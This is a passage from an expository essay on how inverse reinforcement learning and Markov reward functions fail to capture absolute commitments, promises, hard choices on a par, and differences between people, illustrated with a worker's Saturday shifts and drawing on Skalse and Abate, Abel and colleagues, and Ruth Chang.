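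If the premium never exceeds £200, a commitment can be treated as an ordinary weight, because any price comfortably above £200 for the worker's Saturday reproduces the recorded choices. This becomes a problem with larger offers. Any finite weight implies that some premium will probably persuade the worker to work on Saturday, but a worker with an absolute commitment would refuse that premium too.

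### Ranking Saturdays before pay

Such a worker ranks schedules by how few Saturdays they include and uses pay only to break ties, which is called a lexicographic preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward function can almost never express such a preference. They consider someone who has several reward functions and ranks policies by how well they do on each. If a single reward function can reproduce that ranking, so can a weighted sum of the original functions. A weighted sum can't reproduce a lexicographic ranking, except in degenerate cases such as when one of the functions gives every policy the same value.

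No finite weight on avoiding Saturday work is large enough to reproduce the lexicographic worker's choices. Schedule A never involves a Saturday. Schedule B pays £10 a week more but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each week of having to work on Saturday. The lexicographic worker prefers A however small that chance is. If a reward function sets the penalty for a Saturday at £5,000, the expected penalty in B is £5 a week, so B ranks higher. A penalty above £10,000 ranks A higher, but for any finite penalty, a small enough chance of Saturday work puts B ahead again.

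The same proof covers limits. Someone might want as much pay as possible while keeping the expected number of Saturdays worked below a limit. Skalse and Abate show that one reward function can't express that ranking either, unless the limit makes no difference or the two aims already agree.

These results concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate also note that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the present state is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. "Never work on Saturday, and otherwise take the best-paid shift" is therefore easy to reproduce. They regard the full ranking as the better test because learning programs seldom find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward function has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A large weight could be enough for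 a scheduling program that assigns each shift with certainty, but a program that puts people on call would have to compare small risks of Saturday work, and those comparisons would depend heavily on the size of the weight.

Psychologists have studied whether people really have preferences like this. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) introduced that term for values that people say they would not trade for anything else, particularly money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a large sum to save a child's life and spending it on other hospital needs. People thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the child, apparently because he had weighed the trade at all.

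What people say about such trades may be stricter than what they would do. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner found that people often relaxed their absolute statements after thinking about counterexamples, and were more willing to accept a trade if the harm was small or unlikely. This is some evidence against a lexicographic reading. A worker who keeps Saturday holy may well accept a job with a one-in-a-million risk of a Saturday emergency. But these were answers to questionnaires, and willingness to run a tiny risk doesn't show that the worker would agree to work on a Saturday if the pay were high enough. Some people's commitments may be better described as huge weights and others' as absolute rules.

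### Promises and other history

A promise raises a different problem, because the right response to the same offer depends on what the person did earlier. A worker might take the Saturday shift whenever the premium is £20, except in weeks when they have promised to visit a friend. The firm's log records the premium and whether the worker accepted, but not the promises. If the worker makes a promise in half of the weeks, the log shows them accepting half the time, just as it would for a worker who made no promises and was indifferent between working for the £20 premium and having Saturday off.

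A Markov reward function can depend on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. The remedy is to put the relevant piece of history into the state. Let m equal 1 while a promise to visit on Saturday is in force and 0 otherwise. Then

R = w_pay × pay + w_sat × Saturday + w_promise × m × Saturday

where w_promise is negative. Making the promise changes m from 0 to 1, and m returns to 0 after the visit or if the friend releases the worker. With m in the state, the reward no longer depends on history, and the promise has an ordinary weight. The observer does have to know about the promise, though, and more promises need more entries. Ten independent promises that may or may not be in force turn every original state into 1,024. The formula is also silent on why anyone makes promises. A maximiser who only loses reward by breaking them has no reason to make one, so the model needs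 some further reward for making them, such as the friend's peace of mind.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study what happens when the state omits the history that matters. They imagine a designer who can communicate a task to a learning agent only through a reward function. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, each of which should earn more than any unacceptable one. They prove that some tasks have no such reward function, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Going north everywhere or east everywhere is acceptable, but mixing the two isn't. The agent's position doesn't show which way it has been going, and no Markov reward makes only the four consistent policies best.

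One of their abstract examples has the same structure as a familiar sort of promise. A worker promises to work exactly one of the next two Saturdays and doesn't mind which. Two policies keep the promise: work then rest, and rest then work. Two policies break it: working both and resting both. If the state records only which Saturday it is, the values are

V(work, rest) = r₁(work) + γ r₂(rest)
V(rest, work) = r₁(rest) + γ r₂(work)
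V(work, work) = r₁(work) + γ r₂(work)
V(rest, rest) = r₁(rest) + γ r₂(rest)

The top two lines have the same total as the bottom two, so no choice of rewards can make each way of keeping the promise worth more than each way of breaking it. Rewards can do this if the state also records what the worker did on the first Saturday.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such cases are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, usually in an environment with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward function existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks were random rather than based on human commitments, so the exact frequencies mean little here. The test is also useful in itself because, for any finite environment and task of these kinds, an efficient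 algorithm either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that there isn't one.

Bowling and colleagues discuss one of the less important counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward function can value one policy above the other, but a person who only sees what happens would have no reason to want one to. They also emphasise that the results apply to rewards defined over the environment's own states, so a record of promises could still be added. Abel and colleagues are wary of making rewards depend on the entire history, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning becomes impractical.

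Another solution is to use several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterises that set. For the two Saturdays, one reward could count days worked and another could count days rested, with a minimum of one for each. But the earlier difficulty returns if the machine needs one number to maximise.

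Some commitments concern what a person could do. A worker might resolve always to be able to reach a sick friend within an hour, even if the friend never calls. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal, meaning that they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. In any one environment, an ordinary reward function can express such a requirement, for instance by penalising every shift at a site too far from the friend's home. If a new railway line brings some of those sites within an hour of the friend, the penalties for working there become wrong, although the worker's commitment hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward function expresses a modal requirement in every environment, leaving aside cases where the possibilities make no real difference.

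### Inferring rules instead of weights

If a refusal has no natural penalty, a researcher could model it as a rule and use the reward function to describe everything else. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a way to infer such rules and gives the example of a speed limit. It is simpler to say that a driver wants to arrive quickly but may not exceed 100 kilometres an hour than to include a complicated penalty for every speed above that.

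Their method starts from a known reward function R and asks which constraints would make the observed behaviour most probable. Under a set of constraints C, the probability of a sequence of states and actions ξ is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the sequences that obey C. Forbidding tempting sequences makes Z(C) smaller, so the permitted ones become more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most behaviour that the reward function predicted but nobody displayed. The program adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next one would barely improve the fit. Without a stopping rule or some limit on the possible constraints, the best-fitting answer would be to forbid everything that the person happened not to do.

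For the worker who declined 21 Saturdays, the starting reward function might include pay but no dislike of Saturdays. It predicts that the worker will accept a £20 premium 88 percent of the time and larger premiums almost always, which makes the 21 refusals practically impossible. Once the program adds the constraint "no Saturday shifts", every refusal has a probability of 1. The reward function can then keep the value of money inferred from weekday choices, without an invented price for working on Saturday.

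Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and used maximum-entropy IRL on walks across the empty floor to learn a reward function that favoured short routes. The method then correctly inferred from the walks around the obstacle that something blocked the middle. It didn't mark every square of the obstacle, but the squares it did mark made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that were clear.

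In a simulated test on a nine-by-nine grid, the program failed to find one of the true rules, which forbade a diagonal move away from the goal, because hardly anyone would have made that move anyway. Likewise, if a worker doesn't need the money and finds Saturday shifts unpleasant, an observer can't tell whether the worker also refuses them because of a commitment. A refusal is evidence of a rule only if the offer would otherwise tempt the worker.

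The method also depends heavily on the starting reward function. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so researchers generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains whatever the reward doesn't. For example, an infinitely negative weight on working on Saturday produces the same choices as a rule against it. Treating the refusal as a rule makes the model easier to use, but it doesn't show that the worker has such a rule.

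Exceptions are a more practical problem. Scobee and Sastry's method can't infer a constraint that even one observed sequence violates. They hoped to relax this requirement in later work. Suppose a worker keeps Saturday free for 99 weeks and in one week covers for a colleague whose child is in hospital. A strict rule against Saturday work gives this record a probability of zero, so the program must reject the rule. If the premium for Saturday work was £20 every week, an ordinary Boltzmann fit with w_pay at 0.1 gives a free Saturday a value of about £66. Most people would say the worker has a commitment with an exception for emergencies, which neither the strict rule nor the £66 captures. Adding the emergency to the state would capture the exception, if the log recorded the emergency.

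Later methods infer constraints from the behaviour of several people, but mostly constraints that those people share. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, by Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), gives each group of people its own reward weights but imposes one set of constraints on all of them. The test used twenty simulated walks on a six-by-six grid, ten by a walker who preferred grass and ten by one who preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. The program correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither walker had reason to visit.

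Shah and colleagues treat a state as a possible constraint only if nobody in the data visited it. That makes sense for walls and speed limits, which apply to everyone, but not for the firm's hundred workers, fifty of whom regularly take Saturday shifts. If even one person works a Saturday, the program can't infer that anyone else has a rule against it. Personal commitments would need constraints that vary from person to person, even if everyone valued money in the same way.

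### Keeping to a goal that has become worse

The commitments so far have had reasons behind them, such as faith or a promise, but people also seem to commit themselves to trivial goals without being asked. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared people with a planner that maximises expected reward in a Markov decision process, with some Boltzmann noise in its actions. Both moved a hungry character around a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants. People were told to arrive in as few steps as possible and were offered a bonus for efficiency. The instructions didn't mention commitment.

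Fifty students played ten rounds of the first game, knowing that a random drift would sometimes push the character into a neighbouring square. In the last round, the drift was deliberate. As soon as a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character the opposite way, so that the other restaurant was now nearer. Players would have finished sooner by switching, but 35 of the 50 went on to the original restaurant. The planner did so in none of 50 simulated games. In the earlier rounds, where the drifts were random, players also usually kept to the original restaurant when a drift left the two equally far away. They did so in 30 of 41 cases, and the planner in 26 of 52.

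Noise doesn't explain the difference, because more noise would make the planner's moves more variable without biasing them towards the restaurant it had been heading for. The character's position isn't enough to predict a person's next move, since two players in the same square may continue to different restaurants depending on where they were going before. As with the promise, a reward function could describe this if the state included the chosen goal. An observer who leaves the goal out and sees only the final round might conclude that a player liked the original restaurant better, when the player may have picked it arbitrarily a few steps earlier.

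A further experiment suggests that people also limit their own options. Twenty students came to crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other kept both within reach. The distance was the same either way, and the planner favored neither path. When the crossroads came four steps into the journey, people took the path to a single restaurant about 86 percent of the time. An online replication with a different group found a weaker preference of 64 percent after four steps. When the crossroads came at the very start, the preference reversed, and only 34 percent chose the path to a single restaurant. Both preferences vanished when the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that each path kept both options open, so people were probably not just responding to the layout of the barriers.

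Switching would have saved only a couple of steps, so the results don't show how people behave when keeping a commitment costs £200. Some people also did switch. In the first game 15 of the 50 students did so, which Cheng and colleagues suggest could be due to noise, weakness of will or sensible replanning. They also argue that sticking to a goal has benefits the planner's reward leaves out, such as saving the effort of planning again and making one's behaviour predictable to others. They tested the claim about predictability with a program that used Bayes' rule to infer each player's destination from the moves so far. At crossroads several steps into the journey, it identified people's destinations sooner than the planner's. A commitment can therefore make a person easier to understand, as long as the observer's model includes the goal the person has chosen.

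## Commitments made when neither option is better

The two restaurants in that game were equally good, so a player lost nothing by picking one at random. People also commit to one of two very different options, such as two careers, and a coin toss seems a poor way to decide between those. If Ruth Chang's theory of such choices is right, sometimes neither option is better, so inverse reinforcement learning can't infer a better option from every choice.

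Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls a choice hard when each option is better than the other in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Such choices can be trivial, and her main example is choosing a dessert.

### The small-improvement argument

Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. All that matters is which tastes better to this person right now. Chang's argument has three premises:

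1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream does not taste better than the sorbet.

The plain pie and the sorbet are therefore not equally good. If they were, either could replace the other in any comparison, and premise 2 would imply that the pie with cream tastes better than the sorbet, which contradicts premise 3. Neither is better than the other by premise 1, so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

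The first premise relies on people's authority over how things taste to them. The second is easy to satisfy, because if one dollop of cream makes too little difference to notice, another can be added. The argument depends mostly on the third. Chang cites a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that people do make judgments of this kind, although that doesn't prove the judgments correct. The improvement also has to be in taste, since taping a dollar to the plate would add something irrelevant to the original question.

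Chang concludes that the desserts are on a par, not that they are impossible to compare. Being on a par is a fourth way for comparable things to be related, besides better, worse and equally good. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, repeat her argument that very different things can still be compared. It may be hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a dreadful composer, so a sculptor can be compared with a composer.

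Chang explains parity by giving differences in value both a size and a direction. When one option is better, the difference is nonzero and favours that option. When two options are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is nonzero but favours neither. If two numbers differ, one is larger, so no single reward function can represent parity. Parity is also not transitive. The plain pie is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the creamed pie, but the creamed pie is better than the plain one.

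The same thing can happen with shifts. Suppose a worker who likes to paint on Saturdays is offered a Saturday shift with a £50 premium and finds neither option better. If the two were equally good, raising the premium to £55 would make the shift better. But if they are on a par, the worker may agree that £55 is better than £50 and still find the choice just as hard.

### Reasons that people create

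Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from something other than the person's will, such as the pay for a shift or the pleasure of painting. Will-based reasons exist because someone has put their will behind a feature of an option. Her example is a choice between careers in law and philosophy that are on a par. A person who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy makes that excitement a further reason to be a philosopher, and may then have most reason overall to become one. Someone else in a similar situation might commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer, without either person having made a mistake.

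People can also drift, which means choosing an option intentionally without putting their will behind it. They might go to law school because it is the easiest path or would please their parents. Drifting is rational too, since the given reasons don't count against either option.

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, adds that this kind of commitment is internal: nobody else has to know, and the person may make it unconsciously. It is rationally permissible but need not be rationally required. According to *Hard Choices*, the person can undo it a moment later.

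Chang's account covers only some of the workers' commitments, and the painter's is the best example. The worker who promised to visit a sick friend has a given reason, which the promise brought into force, and a promise requires the friend to know about it. The worker who keeps Saturday holy probably thinks that the reason comes from God. Chang also asks where a reason comes from, whereas Sen asks whether acting on it benefits the person.

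The most disputable part of the theory is the claim that willing can create a reason. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that such a power seems mysterious. Her case for it starts from personal relationships. In her example, Harry is $50 short of the price of a theatre ticket. You may have a reason to give him the money if you are committed to him, but not if he is only the barista you chat with every morning. Believing that Harry is wonderful can't be the whole explanation, because everyone has access to the evidence that he is wonderful, and not everyone is committed to him. A critic could still say that the relationship supplies the reason without any act of will.

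Chang also has to explain why people can't create reasons for murder by willing them. Her answer is that given reasons limit the will, so people can create a new reason to choose one option only when the given reasons are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren question this restriction. People make promises and collective decisions even when the given reasons favour one option, so the power to create reasons seems to apply more widely.

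### What a choice no longer shows

Suppose two workers have the same rent and the same talent for painting, and both are offered £50 to work a Saturday shift. One commits to painting and keeps Saturday free. The other commits to saving for a house and takes the shift. On Chang's view, both may choose correctly. The painter's refusal doesn't show that a free Saturday was worth more than £50 to the painter before the commitment, or that it is worth more than £50 to the other worker.

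After the commitment, the painter has more reason to stay at home. If the painter had merely drifted into staying at home, the two options would still be on a par. The usual inference in IRL, that the chosen option probably had at least as much reward as the other, is therefore unsafe. Goodman writes that if Alice picks pie over sorbet, we can't conclude that she thinks the pie is better or equally good.

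Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, considers the obvious reply that people who choose differently must differ in their psychology. She doubts that passive facts about people's psychology explain why some have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving. Someone who rejects will-based reasons can still give this reply, and a statistical model can accommodate it by assigning different weights to different people.

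### Testing the dessert example against the model

The small-improvement argument concerns judgments, but IRL uses choices. Suppose that a large group of people choose between pairs of desserts, with these results:

- plain pie or sorbet: 50 percent choose each
- pie with cream or plain pie: everyone chooses the pie with cream
- pie with cream or sorbet: 50 percent choose each

Under Boltzmann choice with any β above zero, an even split means the two options have equal rewards. The first result therefore requires r(pie) = r(sorbet), and the third requires r(pie with cream) = r(sorbet). The two pies must have equal rewards, so the model predicts an even split between them, but everyone chooses the one with cream. Less extreme data raise the same problem. If 95 percent chose the pie with cream over the plain pie, and plain pie and sorbet split evenly, the model would predict that 95 percent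 choose the pie with cream over the sorbet.

The results refute a single reward function with independent Boltzmann noise, but they don't prove parity. The noise could instead be correlated, because people want pie on some days and sorbet on others, and wanting pie raises the appeal of both pies. Suppose this mood favours the pies by 10 units half the time and the sorbet by 10 units the other half, and cream adds 1 unit. Cream then never changes the choice between pie and sorbet, but it always decides the choice between the two pies, because the mood affects both equally. The Boltzmann formula rules out this correlation because it gives every option an independent shock. Economists have other models, such as the nested logit, for options that share unobserved attractions.

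A smoother version, in which the mood follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, works almost as well. People would then choose the pie with cream over the sorbet 54 percent of the time, and an observer would need many hundreds of choices to distinguish that from an even split.

A mixed population fits the results exactly. Half the people value pie 10 units above sorbet, the other half value sorbet 10 units above pie, and everyone values cream at 1 unit. Each person then has an ordinary reward function and chooses consistently. The even splits come from adding the two halves together. Repeated choices by the same people would help distinguish a mixed population from changing moods.

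Parity doesn't predict these percentages. Chang's theory is about which choices are reasonable, not how often people make them. People facing options on a par might all choose the pie because it is nearer.

### Can an observer learn a commitment?

Goodman argues that IRL fails because what people value depends partly on reasons they create internally, which their outward behaviour doesn't reveal. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, similarly claims that observing behaviour won't uncover the specific content of commitments, since they are internal acts of will. Goodman adds that preferences may remain unsettled until the moment of choice. He cites research by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, who found that people's answers differ systematically depending on whether they choose between options or price them. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that an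 observer needs extra assumptions to infer a person's reward function, whereas Goodman thinks there may be no settled preference to infer before the choice.

His claim about behaviour is too strong. Suppose the painter gets the same £50 offer for a Saturday shift every week for 40 weeks, accepts 10 of the first 20, then commits to painting and accepts none of the last 20. A model with one constant weight on Saturday fits best when it predicts a 25 percent chance of acceptance every week. A model whose weight changes at week 21 can predict 50 percent before the change and almost zero after it, which makes the record about 5,600 times as probable. Some of that advantage comes from choosing the date of the change to suit the data, but the commitment is still clearly detectable in the painter's choices.

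A reward function that changes over time can therefore fit the painter's choices. Equivalently, the state could record whether the commitment is in force, as it did for promises. But an internal commitment is harder to record than a promise, which a log could include because another person knows about it. An observer may have to infer the commitment from the same choices it is supposed to explain.

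The observer also learns less than the good fit suggests. From twenty refusals, the observer can tell that the painter now keeps Saturdays free, but not whether the commitment is to painting, to rest or to having Saturdays free. If the firm introduced an evening shift that left the daylight free, those three commitments could lead to different choices. This supports a more modest version of Chang's claim, that an observer can tell from behaviour that something has changed, but often not what the person has committed to.

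Predicting the commitment in advance is harder. If the given reasons are on a par, they don't determine which way the worker will go, so a forecast based on perfect knowledge of them might still be 50 percent. Other facts could help. For example, a worker who has just rented a studio is more likely to commit to painting, and a program could learn such patterns from other people's histories. Michael Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang accepts that machines can predict how people would commit.

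Even an accurate reward function for the painter may not apply to other people. Its weight on free Saturdays after week 20 includes a reason that the painter created by making a commitment. A new employee with the same given reasons has made no such commitment, so the painter's refusals don't show that the newcomer should have Saturdays free, and more data about the painter wouldn't help.

It is also hard to tell commitment from drift. Suppose the firm's booking form has Wednesday already ticked. A worker who leaves the form unchanged will never work on Saturday and will look just like the painter. If the firm ticked Saturday instead, the drifter would probably follow the new default and the painter would probably change it back. Even this test isn't conclusive, because people get attached to routines and Chang allows a committed person to withdraw the commitment at any time. In the restaurant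 game, most players kept going to a restaurant they may have picked arbitrarily, so persistence alone doesn't prove that someone created a reason.

### Rival accounts of hard choices

Philosophers disagree about what makes these choices hard, and whether there is a single reward function to find depends on which answer is right. One answer is that either the pie or the sorbet is better, but the person doesn't know which. Someone who is very unsure how the two compare will still be unsure after a little cream is added to one of them, so ignorance explains the small-improvement pattern and is compatible with a single reward function.

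Chang replies that people can know all they need to about how two desserts taste to them. She says much the same about a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, where the only question is which the person would find more painful. For other choices, she argues that practical certainty is enough. You can carry on to work because you are certain enough that you turned off the kitchen lights, and you can be certain enough in the same way that neither of two options is better. The reply is most convincing for desserts. People choosing between two careers have not tried both, so ignorance could explain much of the difficulty there.

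Another answer is that the comparison is vague. In the philosopher John Broome's version, as Laitinen and Sahlgren summarise it, we line up churches from the most to the least impressive and compare each one with Stonehenge. The best churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and the worst are less so, but for some in between it is indeterminate which is more impressive. Chang objects that we could then settle a hard choice by arbitrarily making the vague idea more precise, and that this understates how hard it is to choose a career. Her objection depends on an intuition about what a hard choice demands, and it is weaker for holidays than for careers. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) combines the approaches by treating uncertainty about values in the design of AI systems as a problem of vagueness and using Chang's theory to illustrate the dilemmas.

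The options may also be incomparable. Chang distinguishes this from incommensurability, meaning that no common unit measures both options. A choice can be easy without a common unit, since a lifetime achievement is plainly better than a slice of pie. Incomparability is more serious because the options can't be ranked at all. Joseph Raz holds that choosing between incomparable options can still be rational. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, for example, wanting the pear can justify choosing it. Chang answers that if the want was relevant, the original comparison should already have included it, so Raz counts it twice. If it wasn't relevant, introducing it changes the choice situation.

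### Using a set of utility functions

Vagueness, incomparability and parity all leave gaps in a person's ranking. Decision theorists call such a ranking incomplete, and one way to represent it is with a set U of utility functions (a utility function does the same job here as a reward function). The person prefers A to B only if every function in the set agrees:

A is preferred to B if and only if u(A) > u(B) for every u in U

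Two functions are enough to represent the dessert example. The first gives the sorbet 0, the plain pie 2 and the pie with cream 3, and the second gives them 5, 2 and 3. Both rank the pie with cream above the plain pie, but the first ranks the sorbet below both pies and the second ranks it above both. A small improvement to the pie, such as adding cream, doesn't change where the sorbet ranks, but a pie worth 6 under both functions would rank above the sorbet in both.

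Hájek and Rabinowicz compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, builds on this comparison and suggests that a machine could hold several reward models with slightly different weights, act when they all agree, and treat disagreement as the sign of a hard choice. Wang does not test the proposal.

Every reward function in Wang's set is an acceptable way to weigh the objectives, and none is the true one. The distribution that Bayesian IRL produces may look similar, but it expresses uncertainty about which reward function is true, so more data should narrow it.

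For the worker who likes to paint, the set might contain every price for a free Saturday from £30 to £80. The worker refuses a £20 premium, accepts £100 and finds £50 hard. If the worker then commits to painting, the new reason might raise the range to between £100 and £200. The worker now refuses £50 without hesitation but finds £150 hard. Laitinen and Sahlgren make the general point that a commitment can settle one hard choice and create others later, when the rejected option improves.

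The set is hard to infer from choices. If the worker accepts £50 once, we learn only that at least one function in the set prices a Saturday at £50 or less. If the worker accepts £50 in half the weeks, a Boltzmann fit will give a price of exactly £50 with some noise, but we can't tell from the log whether that is right or whether the worker has a range of prices and drifts within it. We also can't tell from the set why the ranking has gaps, since vagueness, incomparability and parity would all produce the same disagreement among its functions.

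### Leaving the commitment to people

Wang argues that machine agents can't identify hard choices and couldn't resolve them if they did. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of objectives gives every option a score, so it always rates one of two options as better or both as equal. Randomness in the agent's choices doesn't show that a choice is hard, because uncertainty and equality also make choices random.

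A common alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. This doesn't identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be kept, since each does better on some objective, but the choice between them is easy.

Wang also explains why data about people's choices are unreliable here. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over. A questionnaire could offer "incommensurable" as an answer, Wang's term for any case where neither option is better and they aren't equal. But respondents would have to distinguish that from being indifferent or unsure, and Wang doubts this would work on a large scale.

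Wang accepts that large language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but counts this as playing the part of a decision-maker, not as making a choice. This distinction matters less if we only want a warning that a choice is hard. A scheduling program could act on a correct warning whether or not the model had really faced the choice.

On Wang's account, an agent facing a hard choice has to resolve it by reconsidering its own objectives and so forming a preference. Wang thinks that no known machine can do this as people do, and that building one might be dangerous because its objectives could move away from ours. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots have no power to create will-based reasons, and that designers can't simply use their own power to do so in advance. A robot programmed always to favour one option doesn't recognise the choice as hard, and may later face other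 hard choices its designers didn't foresee.

Chang herself proposes leaving the commitment to people. *Human in the Loop!* argues that machines should be able to recognise hard choices. It holds that a machine may flip a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but never when they are on a par. In The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), she describes a system that defers to a person, who then commits to an option or drifts into it. For the worker with a range of £30 to £80, the scheduling program would assign shifts as usual when the premium was outside the range and ask the worker when it was inside.

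The proposal doesn't require predicting a commitment, and Chang thinks prediction would be a poor substitute anyway. On Cheng's account of her talk, if a machine acts on a predicted commitment that the person never actually makes, its values will differ from the person's. For example, a program might correctly predict that a worker would commit to painting if asked, and so keep every Saturday free. But if nobody asks, the worker may never make the commitment. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, she compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose a child's career, spouse and city, which may be good choices but aren't the child's own.

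Chang is leading a project to build systems of this kind. *The Parity Model*, by Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes it as a one-year effort with simplified models. One application is recruitment, where the system would flag a hard choice between candidates and ask the hiring committee to clarify what matters. The committee's answer would also change how the system handles later cases. The team is developing an app that uses language models to help people recognise their own hard choices and find commitments that might resolve them.

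Recognising parity could require new kinds of data. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a program can't identify which options are on a par by scoring each one, because parity isn't transitive. The training data would have to record judgments about pairs of options, which would make it much more complex. Asking people also takes time. Wang notes that a self-driving car can't hand over every hard choice to its passenger, and that picking at random is sometimes acceptable. A weekly roster leaves time to ask, but workers with the same given reasons may give different answers, and one reward function for the whole firm can't represent that difference.

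## What one reward function fitted to everyone's choices returns

A firm can still fit one reward function to everybody's choices, and the software will run without an error. The result has the same form as a reward function for one person, but it may not describe anyone in the firm. What it describes depends partly on whether the data are accepted offers, journeys or comparisons.

### One price for a hundred workers

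Take the firm in which fifty workers choose by pay alone and fifty never work on Saturday. Suppose that the pay-driven workers are Boltzmann choosers with w_pay at 0.1 and w_sat at zero. At a premium of £x, each of them takes the Saturday shift with probability

1 / ( 1 + exp(−x/10) )

Suppose also that the firm experiments by paying no premium in half the weeks and £20 in the other half. The pay-driven workers take Saturday 50 percent of the time without a premium and 88 percent with one. The other workers never take Saturday. Across the whole firm, Saturday is therefore taken 25 percent of the time without a premium and 44 percent with one.

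A pooled fit has two weights and can match both shares exactly:

w_sat = log(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10
w_sat + 20 w_pay = log(0.44 / 0.56) = −0.24

This makes w_pay about 0.043 and the price of a Saturday about £26, which is not the price for any worker. The pay-driven workers are indifferent between the shifts when there is no premium, so their price is zero, and the others refuse every premium. The weight on pay is also less than half of what it should be for the pay-driven workers, because the same weight has to fit the choices of the fifty people who ignore the premium.

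The errors grow outside the range of the data. At a premium of £60, the pooled function predicts that 81 of the hundred workers will take Saturday. In fact 50 will, and no premium can raise that number.

Rosters based on this function would suit neither group. At £30 it rates Saturday above Wednesday for everyone, including the fifty workers who will refuse it, and at £20 it rates Wednesday higher, even for the fifty who take Saturday 88 percent of the time. But the pooled function correctly predicts how many people will turn up for £20, if that is all the firm wants to know.

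The pooled price isn't an average of the workers' prices either. No average exists if the fifty workers would refuse at any price, so suppose instead that they refuse out of a very strong dislike, with w_sat at −30 and so a price of £300. The average price in the firm is then £150, but the pooled fit still returns £26, because refusals at £20 barely distinguish a price of £300 from one of £3,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the general point that populations with different average rewards can produce identical shares of choices.

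The £26 estimate also depends on which premiums the firm offered. If the firm offers £0, £20 and £60 for a third of the weeks each, the best pooled fit puts the price of a Saturday at about £54, although none of the workers has changed. With a correct model, extra premiums would make the estimate more precise without systematically shifting it.

### Routes that nobody took

Like the fit to one worker, a pooled fit matches feature totals, but for the whole group. The fit above therefore matches the firm's number of Saturday shifts and its spending on premiums exactly, but it need not be right about any one worker. The same thing happens when the data are journeys.

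In a hypothetical park, the path forks twice, and the two forks are identical. Half the visitors are cyclists, who go left both times, and the other half are horse riders, who go right both times. The log doesn't record which group a visitor belongs to, and the only features are the numbers of left and right turns. The average journey has one left turn and one right turn.

Maximum-entropy IRL matches these averages with a policy that goes left half the time at each fork. A quarter of its journeys go left twice, a quarter go right twice, and half turn one way at the first fork and the other way at the second. Nobody in the data took one of these mixed routes, which are bad for both cyclists and riders.

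Other policies also match the averages. One tosses a coin at the entrance and then goes left twice or right twice, which reproduces the real traffic. Another always goes left and then right, a route that nobody took. Separate features for each fork would exclude this last policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) notes that when the data come from several people, usually no deterministic policy matches the pooled averages, so the learned policy has to be random.

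A researcher who suspected the problem could record the first turn in the state and add a feature for changing sides. Nobody changed sides, so the fitted penalty would grow without limit, as the weight on Saturday did for the worker who refused every offer. The model would then stop predicting mixed routes. But the two routes people actually took would still have equal reward, and a program that used the reward function to guide a cyclist would choose the horse path half the time.

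### When the choosers are like-minded

Matching the average can be a sensible aim if people differ only a little. Noothigattu and colleagues study n people who each act perfectly according to a personal vector of weights

w_i = w* + η_i

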